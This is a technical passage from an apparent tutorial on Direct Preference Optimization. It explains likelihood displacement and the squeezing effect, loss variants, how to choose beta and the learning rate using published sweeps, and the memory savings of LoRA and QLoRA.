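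Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar fixed the problem, which supports the idea that similarity causes it. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Training on fewer pairs could explain a smaller fall, but not a rise. DPO also worked as intended on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models.

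The result is stronger evidence for the role of similarity than for this particular score. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, while pairs with one of each tended to have low ones, so keeping only the mixed pairs would select many of the same examples as keeping those with low scores.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair changes the probabilities of answers with related meanings in other pairs, and suggests that this is another cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that displacement can happen even when the pairs do not contradict each other.

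### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the fall in the preferred answer's probability to the softmax function. When a training step lowers the probability of one token, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token gains most, and the others can become less likely even though their scores have risen. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the token being pushed down was already unlikely.

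Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step with a step size of 1 pushes down only the last. Its score falls by 0.99, while the other scores rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.056 and 0.002. The leading token gains 0.10, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the last token had a probability of only 0.01 to begin with.

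But DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If the preferred token is the one at 0.20, its score rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1, and the effects on the other scores cancel. The probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.067 and 0.003, so the preferred token's probability has doubled to 0.41. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO can never make the preferred token less likely in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect, which is a single token with a fixed hidden embedding. They conclude that squeezing can't be the full explanation.

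The objection holds only where both tokens follow the same text. After the two answers diverge, the upward and downward pushes act at different positions and no longer cancel, so squeezing can still occur. Ren and Sutherland say that the effect becomes more complicated in real training, which involves whole answers and pushes in both directions.

Their experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and several kinds of unrelated text, and all of them became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the policy's most probable token at each position in the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). So the policy had become much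 more certain of its top choices, which could explain why overtrained models repeat phrases. But DPO usually runs for only one epoch, so these results probably exaggerate the effect. The sum also doesn't show that any particular answer became more likely, because the most probable tokens can change during training and need not form a coherent answer.

Squeezing suggests the odd remedy of making the rejected answers more likely before pushing them down. Ren and Sutherland ran the SFT stage on both answers in each pair, not just the preferred one, and then applied DPO. Before DPO, this model lost slightly to one with ordinary SFT, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After two epochs the judges differed more, at 65% and 52%, so the improvement is likely real but its size is uncertain.

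The two explanations differ on which training pairs are dangerous. The CHES account implies that they are pairs with similar answers, while the squeezing account implies that they are pairs whose rejected answer the policy would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the problem to such "easy negatives", because DPO's weight doesn't fully suppress their gradient. A rejected answer from a much weaker model, as in delta learning, would therefore look safe under the CHES account but risky under the squeezing account.

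### The 3D-Properties analysis

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same decline as three stages: a drastic drop in rejected answers, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those answers, and a dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. They start from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, whose ratio is

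$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the preferred answer is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as an equal change in the preferred answer's. Yan and colleagues infer that the rejected answer increasingly dominates training.

This ratio has limited significance, because a change in the network's weights moves an unlikely answer's probability by a correspondingly small amount, which cancels the factor of 100. The gradient formula for DPO shows that the two answers always have equal and opposite effects on the loss when measured in log-probabilities. The softmax function does create a real imbalance, since raising a token whose probability is already 0.95 barely changes the scores, while pushing down a token at 0.01 still changes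 them a lot.

The experiments are more persuasive. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, the preferred answers gained probability early in training and lost it later, while answers outside the data gained. Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using two kinds of answer pairs. The model had written both answers in one kind. The other kind came from outside the model, with a textbook solution as the preferred answer and a weaker model's answer as the rejected one. GPT-4 gave the 13B model full marks on 32.2% of test problems before training, 37.1% after DPO on its own answers and 26.8% after DPO on the outside answers. For the 33B model the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so the outside answers improved its score, though by less than its own answers did.

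Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that a model's own rejected answers start with a higher probability, which then falls more slowly. But training on a model's own answers is not safe in general. In the refusal experiment, each model had written both answers itself, and displacement still did serious damage.

### When displacement is harmless

A moderate fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is not in itself a fault. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that such a fall is inevitable. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and their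 average is −0.51, even if the answer that gained probability is the better one.

The argument applies to preferred answers only if they resemble a random sample of the reference model's output. SFT on the preferred answers makes the model's output more like them, but choosing the better answer in each pair makes them less like a random sample. In this example, the preferred answer becomes more likely if it is always the one whose probability rose to 0.9. Preferred answers also became more likely in the low-CHES groups, so a fall is not inevitable.

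A fall in the preferred answer's probability matters less when there are many other good answers. An open-ended request has thousands, and Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign for such requests. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful. They suggest this explains why earlier reports found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Log-probabilities alone can't show whether displacement is benign or harmful, so one has to sample answers from the policy and read or score them.

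### Changing the loss

Three modifications make the loss depend on more than the difference. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. The simplest adds an SFT term, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(h_w - h_l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO-Positive, the loss behind the Smaug models, applies a penalty only when the preferred answer has fallen below its starting probability:

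$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_w - h_l + \lambda \min(0, h_w)]\big)$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead reduce the weight of the rejected answer by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_w - f\, h_l]\big)$$

The table compares the losses for the two cases from the start of this section, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference log-probability of −40 for the preferred answer.

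| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −8 | Log-ratios −5 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 4.113 | 4.813 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda$ = 5 | 0.313 | 1.701 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.9 | 0.335 | 0.356 |

All three now favour the policy that raised the preferred answer. The SFT term is easy to make too strong. At the first step, DPO multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by only 0.05 ($\beta$ times the starting weight of 0.5), so a $\lambda$ of 1 makes the SFT push 20 times as strong. The DPO push then weakens as the margin grows, while the SFT coefficient stays constant. Some later losses, such as ORPO, include an SFT term from the start. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering by CHES raised the rates further.

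Yang and colleagues show that if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, one DPO-Shift step raises the preferred answer's probability more than a DPO step would. The gradients did point in similar directions for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs under a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. In some of those pairs the answers are nearly identical, and in one, both are the single word "Female." The DPO-Shift step also usually leaves a smaller margin between the two answers, and both effects grow as $f$ gets lower.

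Yan and colleagues had tried much the same idea, using a separate $\beta$ for each answer. In a poem-writing task with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for the preferred answer, lowering the rejected answer's $\beta$ below 0.08, which corresponds to an $f$ of 0.8, brought no consistent improvement.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether reducing displacement improves the model. With $f$ at 0.95, perplexity on the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these figures correspond to probabilities of about 22% and 5%. But the same setting did not improve scores on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4o scored out of 10. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44, against 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.875 with either method. Of the 16 ways of setting $f$ that were tested, seven beat DPO with Llama and three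 with Qwen. The best scores were 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen, but the best of 16 results will show some improvement by chance.

DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and instructed to reward closeness to it, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely. These results therefore give little reason to expect that making the preferred answers more probable will also improve the policy's own answers in general chat.

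Other proposals keep the log-ratios unchanged. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty used to derive DPO's loss with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the pairs that a similarity filter would discard but uses them only as comparison signals, on the grounds that a pair can be informative even when training directly on it does harm.

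## What beta controls and how to choose it

Most of the worked examples so far use a $\beta$ of 0.1, a common default. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested values up to 0.2 on Anthropic HH and on programming problems. A value of 0.1 did well across models and tasks, while too large a value could hurt both DPO and PPO. In some later sweeps, values ten times smaller did better. The best choice depends on the exact loss, the learning rate, the preference pairs and the benchmark, so a value copied from another project can be badly wrong.

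### A price and a target

In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it sets how large the gap $g = h_w - h_l$ between the two answers' log-ratios must be to express a given preference. The implied probability that the preferred answer wins is $\sigma(\beta g)$, so a 73% probability requires $\beta g = 1$, which means a gap of 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 100 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

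A gap of 100 changes the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about $10^{43}$, but for long answers this is a modest change per token. If each answer has 500 tokens, and one gains 50 in log-probability while the other loses 50, the probability of a typical token changes by about 10%.

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it also scales the gap $g$ in the loss. The gap is how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, measured in log-probability. These two roles are consistent. At the optimum of the objective, a reward difference of 1 produces a gap of $1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows larger gaps. However, most pairs appear in the data once, with no conflicting label, and the best fit to such a pair is an infinite gap at any $\beta$. This objection motivated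 IPO, a later variant of the loss. In practice, $\beta$ mainly determines how large the gap grows before a pair stops having much effect on training. At a gap of 50, the gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta g)$ is 0.007 with $\beta$ at 0.1, but still 0.38 with $\beta$ at 0.01.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how the loss treats the log-ratios. Some variants divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. For 500-token answers, this makes the gap between the two log-ratios 500 times smaller, so a $\beta$ of 5 in these variants corresponds to 0.01 in standard DPO. The conversion is exact only if both answers are 500 tokens long.

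### Beta and the learning rate

The full factor in front of the gradient is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$, so $\beta$ enters it twice:

| Gap | Factor at $\beta$ = 0.1 | Factor at $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 31 | 0.004 | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

With plain gradient descent, the run with the smaller $\beta$ would start ten times more slowly and make larger updates than the other run only on pairs whose gap exceeds about 31. But DPO runs normally use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. If every gradient is ten times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink tenfold, so the step stays the same. The cancellation is not quite exact, because Adam adds a small constant to the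 denominator and many training scripts also clip large gradients.

Under Adam, therefore, lowering $\beta$ barely changes the size of the early steps, but each pair contributes to the gradient for longer, so the policy moves further at the same learning rate. A smaller $\beta$ probably needs a smaller learning rate, so a sweep over $\beta$ at a single learning rate can lead to the wrong value.

### A sweep over five sizes of Qwen3

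Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied $\beta$ and the learning rate together in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They tried the same nine combinations on every model, using learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and added others to bring the total to between 10 and 18 per model. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks, with a language model as judge, and on seven fixed tests of mathematics, science, common sense and similar skills.

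At 4 billion parameters, the best combination of these two numbers scored about 295 points above the worst in Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. That gap corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. The worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

Loss on held-out pairs barely helped identify good combinations. Its rank correlation with quality was 0.18 on the chat benchmarks and 0.10 on the fixed tests. For the 0.6B model, the combination with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. Loss was still unreliable when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same $\beta$, as its correlation with overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. Reward accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the margins, correlated strongly with quality for the two smallest models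 but not for the three larger ones.

A $\beta$ of 0.01 gave the best average score across all eleven benchmarks at every model size. It was also the lowest value in the grid, so the best value may be lower still. The grid did not include the usual 0.1, as its highest $\beta$ was 0.04, or 0.08 for the 4B model. An earlier search by the same team allowed values up to 1 and chose values between 0.011 and 0.064, but it chose them by held-out loss, which the team found unreliable.

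The best learning rate on the same average rose from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6B to 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7B, then fell to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14B. It also depended on the benchmark. For the 8B model, the best rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the fixed tests.

Settings transferred poorly between model sizes. Of the nine shared combinations, one was best for both the 0.6B and 1.7B models but almost the worst for the 4B model. Settings transferred even less well between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The last column of the table shows how the best combination for Dolci did on UltraFeedback, on a scale from 0 (the best of the nine) to 1 (the worst).

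| Model | Best on Dolci: learning rate, $\beta$ | Best on UltraFeedback: learning rate, $\beta$ | Regret on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best combination on each dataset was the worst on the other. UltraFeedback was also the smaller dataset, with about 469 updates per epoch against about 2,031 for Dolci, so the higher learning rate that worked best there may partly make up for the shorter run. The shorter run would not explain the higher $\beta$. But the two winning combinations at 8B and 14B differ by a factor of four in both $\beta$ and learning rate, which fits the idea that a larger $\beta$ allows a larger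 learning rate.

Partial runs can help compare combinations on a limited budget. After 600 updates, about 30% of the epoch, the ranking of the combinations already resembled the final one, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the combination that led at that point also gave the best final result. On UltraFeedback, the correlations at 30%, measured on the chat benchmarks, were between 0.65 and 0.85. Earlier checkpoints are riskier. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation was only 0.08 at 20% of training and recovered to 0.72 by 30%.

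Each combination was run only once, so some differences between neighbouring combinations may be due to chance. The batch size was 128 throughout. Three Llama models provide a small check on whether the findings hold outside Qwen3. The nine combinations ranked similarly for the smallest Llama and Qwen3 models (correlation 0.67), but the rankings tended to be reversed for the two larger pairs (−0.67 and −0.40).

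### The Apertus sweeps

Apertus is a family of fully open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, describe a sweep over a wider range of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 1, on an 8B SFT model. The 60 runs covered four learning rates and three batch sizes. Of the ten best runs, five used a $\beta$ of 0.05, four used 0.1 and one used 0.01. Batch size made little difference. The best run, with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, raised the average over 16 benchmarks from 47.8% to 51.9%.

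The ten best averages lay within half a point of each other, so the exact winner means little. The individual benchmarks differed much more. Three of the ten runs shared a learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and a batch size (512), which leaves $\beta$ as the only difference:

| Benchmark | SFT model | $\beta$ = 0.01 | $\beta$ = 0.05 | $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 5.1 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 32.5 |
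| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 60.1 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.6 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.0 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 36.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 47.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.8 |

The run with the lowest $\beta$ improved most on chat and mathematics but became worse than the SFT model at following checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The average score hardly changes with $\beta$ in this range, so it does not reflect this trade-off.

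A second grid used the length-averaged loss, with $\beta$ at 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 25, and later 50 and 100. The best value was 25, which is equivalent to 0.05 in the ordinary loss if answers are 500 tokens long. This grid gives the clearest evidence that a smaller $\beta$ needs a smaller learning rate. Of the first four values, only 25 gave a model that beat the SFT model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With $\beta$ at 5, the gain was 4.1 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but 2.5 points at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Values above 25 constrained the model too much, and the best gain fell from 5.5 points at 25 to 4.4 at 50 and 3.2 at 100.

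The sweeps of online DPO, which samples new answers during training, are less informative about $\beta$. For the 8B model, Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and varied only the learning rate, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. A bug also caused the answers to be sampled from the initial policy instead of the current one.

On the 70B model, the same setting raised the chat score from 6.4 to 15.7 but lowered mathematics from 27.2 to 20.7 and coding from 60.5 to 44.3, while the average answer shrank from 280 tokens to 160. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ at 0.25, chat rose only to 10.7, but mathematics reached 28.7 and coding barely changed, at 60.0. We can't tell from these runs whether the larger $\beta$ protected mathematics and coding, because the learning rate also changed. Only the comparison between 0.25 and 0.35 at the lower learning rate isolates $\beta$, and the differences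 there are small. The larger value lowered chat by 1.5 points and raised mathematics by 0.6 and coding by 1.0.

### When the policy moves too far

A low $\beta$ can also ruin a model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used DPO to steer models towards answers that express particular values, such as tradition or self-expression. With a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Llama 3.3 70B degenerated into counting sequences or repetition, so they trained its self-expression version with a $\beta$ of 0.2 and kept 0.05 for all their other runs. Model size alone can't explain the collapse, since 0.05 was acceptable for the same model with other preference labels. The learning rate was also four times the one that damaged the 70B Apertus model, so a lower learning rate might have helped as much as a higher $\beta$.

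Collapse is an extreme case, and over-optimisation usually looks less dramatic. A simple calculation shows why a small $\beta$ invites it. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The formula for the best policy then raises the average reward by $1/\beta$ and gives a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$:

| $\beta$ | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
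|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a typical answer from the best policy would be 10 standard deviations above the reference model's average reward. The reference model would produce an answer that good about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Preference pairs contain no information about such answers, so the implicit reward for them is extrapolation. Real rewards are not normally distributed that far out, but lowering $\beta$ still moves the theoretical optimum further from anything the data can support.

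Useful DPO runs therefore stop well short of the optimum, and the learning rate and number of updates provide much of the limit on drift from the reference model that the KL penalty provides in RLHF. Once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model, further training makes it worse, as in the Pythia run described earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found such declines over a wide range of KL divergences, often before the end of the first epoch.

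Setting $\beta$ does not cap the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model. A short run with a small $\beta$ can end closer to the reference model than a long run with a large one. Measuring how far the policy has moved requires fresh samples from it. The log-ratios of answers in the dataset are not enough, because over-optimisation may affect only answers that the dataset lacks.

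### A different beta for each batch or pair

A single $\beta$ applies to every pair, although some pairs contrast a good answer with a terrible one and others contain two answers of similar quality. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best value depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. The "low gap" data were the original Anthropic HH pairs. For the "high gap" data, each rejected answer was replaced with one from a small SFT model. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from about 42% to 33% on the low-gap data but increased it on the high-gap data.

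They then let $\beta$ vary from batch to batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average margin in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average of $\bar{M}$ over training, $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $\beta_0$ is normally 0.1. $\beta$ is larger for batches whose pairs the policy already separates well. The full method also keeps only 80% of each batch and is more likely to drop pairs with unusually large or small margins.

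| Win rate on Anthropic HH (%) | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Varying $\beta$ only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Varying $\beta$ and filtering | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

For the two smaller models, changing $\beta$ contributed a point or less, and most of the gain appeared only with the filter. The changes in $\beta$ are probably small. If margins have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 64 typically differs from the overall mean by about 0.125, so even with $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ mostly stays between 0.09 and 0.11. For larger models, Wu and colleagues report gains in AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate of 2.6 points for Mistral 7B and 2.9 for Llama 3 8B.

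Setting $\beta$ separately for each pair by the same rule worked badly. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% with $\beta$ set for each batch and 16.8% with $\beta$ set for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, whose extreme margins led to extreme values of $\beta$.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by fixing each pair's $\beta$ before training. Language models rate, from 0 to 1, how much the two answers differ and their confidence that the label is right. The product of the two ratings sets $\beta$ on a linear scale from 0.03 to 0.3. For example, a difference of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 give 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.72, or about 0.22.

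They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with ordinary DPO at the best of three $\beta$ values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the best version of their method beat DPO by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 4B and 0.1 for Qwen3 4B, but trailed it by 1.3 for Mistral 7B and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They chose those best versions from more candidates than they tried for the baseline. The default version, which combines all the ratings, trailed tuned DPO on all three models where they tested it. The baseline also included no $\beta$ below 0.1, where the best values in the Apertus and Qwen3 sweeps fell. The method can therefore replace a sweep over $\beta$, but it requires annotating 60,000 pairs, and there is little evidence that it trains better models.

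Both methods give a larger $\beta$ to pairs with a clearer difference, but Wu and colleagues do so to make updates on those pairs more cautious, while He and colleagues do so to make them stronger. Either can be right, depending on the stage of training. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ implies that raising $\beta$ strengthens the pull on pairs with a margin $\beta g$ below about 1.28 and weakens it on pairs above that. A pair with a large $\beta$ therefore counts for more early in training and less once the policy has learned it. Adam does not cancel this effect, because the factor differs between pairs.

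It is also uncertain whether clear differences between the answers call for a larger $\beta$. The reasoning behind β-DPO implies that Dolci, which was built to have clear differences, should need a larger $\beta$ than UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues found the reverse at four of the five model sizes. Although the learning rate and the length of training also differed in most of those comparisons, how different the answers look is not yet a reliable guide to $\beta$.

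### A procedure for choosing beta

The evidence supports tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate together in a small search on the actual model and data. For training all of a model's weights with the ordinary loss, the search could go as follows.

1. Check whether the loss sums or averages the log-ratios, and convert any borrowed value of $\beta$ accordingly.

2. Decide what to measure before looking at results. For a chat model, that means several chat benchmarks or a set of one's own prompts, plus tests of any skills that must not get worse, such as coding. The SFT model needs the same tests, because a bad DPO run can end up below it.

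3. Find a rough learning rate. Around 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable start for an 8B model. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, offer a cheaper search that trains only the model's last block (one of its repeated layers). To get the rate for the whole model, one divides the best rate by the number of blocks if training keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, or by the square root of that number if it updates 16-bit weights directly. With 32 blocks and 32-bit copies, a best rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the last block becomes 10⁻⁶. Their method picks the rate with the lowest training loss, and a low DPO loss is weak evidence of quality, so the result should only set the centre of the grid.

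4. Try $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with three learning rates, each two or three times the last. Plan every run at full length, with the learning-rate schedule to match, but pause it at about 30%. The partial results of Mahadik and colleagues come from checkpoints of full-length runs, so they don't show that a complete schedule squeezed into 30% of the updates would rank the settings in the same way.

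5. Score the nine checkpoints and finish the best three. The whole search costs about as much training as five full runs.

6. If the winner lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid in that direction. If the leading runs are within a point or so of each other, repeat them with another random seed, or take the one that has moved least from the reference model.

7. Read a sample of the winner's answers. Repetition, a sharp change in length or a loss of skill in one area suggests that the policy has moved too far. A lower learning rate, a larger $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint may each fix that, and changing one at a time shows which of them did.

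## Training with a 4-bit backbone and low-rank adapters

Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO needs more memory than most graphics cards have. The usual solution is to freeze the model, store it in 4-bit precision and train a small set of added weights. DPO benefits from this more than supervised fine-tuning does, because the frozen model can also serve as the reference model.

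### What fills the memory

For each parameter of the policy, training needs space for the weight itself, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps. This budget assumes 16-bit weights and gradients, with 32-bit numbers for the optimiser:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
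| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Reference model, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | 18 | 126 GB |

An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre card, holds 40 or 80 GB.

Some training code omits the 32-bit master copy and updates the 16-bit weights directly. This is risky for DPO because its learning rates are so small, and Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is over 100 times too small to survive rounding. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses that learning rate and keeps its weights in 32-bit for this reason.

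The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Each DPO example has two answers, so it produces about twice as many activations as an SFT example. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In a model with 32 layers and hidden embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the stored inputs for two sequences of 1,024 tokens take about 0.5 GB, plus working space for the layer being recomputed.

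The token scores, or logits, can take more memory, because every position has one for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the 32-bit logits for the same two sequences fill 1.05 GB, and the softmax and its gradient may each need another copy of that size. The training code for *BA-DPO* avoids this peak by processing the positions in chunks, so it never holds all the logits at once.

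### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapter doesn't change the model's behaviour at first.

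Rank-16 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of the 32 layers of a Llama 7B model have 40 million parameters in total. Even in 32-bit precision, their weights, gradients and Adam averages take only 0.64 GB.

LoRA also saves computation. In full fine-tuning, each weight matrix requires three large multiplications per step: one in the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts LoRA's total computation at slightly more than two thirds that of full fine-tuning. In DPO the saving is closer to a quarter, because full fine-tuning and LoRA both also need a forward pass through the reference model.

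### Storing the backbone in 4 bits

With LoRA alone, the frozen backbone still takes 14 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this by storing the backbone in 4 bits per weight while keeping the adapters in 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Pretrained weights roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. QLoRA's 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4) format therefore places its values close together near zero and further apart towards the extremes, so that each value represents about the same number of weights.

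The NF4 levels run from −1 to 1, so QLoRA scales the weights to fit that range. It splits them into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value. If that value is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375. The nearest NF4 level is 0.338, and multiplying it by 0.08 when the weight is needed gives 0.027 instead of the original 0.03. An unusually large weight squeezes the others in its block into a few levels near zero, so keeping blocks small limits how many weights it affects.

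Each block needs its own scaling constant, which adds half a bit per weight when stored in 32 bits. Double quantisation compresses these constants to 8 bits, in blocks of 256, which cuts the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. This saves about 0.3 GB for a 7B model and 3 GB for a 65B model.

The frozen weights are stored in 4 bits, but the software converts them back to bfloat16 whenever a layer needs them for a multiplication. Gradients pass through these weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but never change them. QLoRA also uses paged optimisers, which move Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory when an unusually long batch would overflow the GPU's memory, and bring them back for the update.

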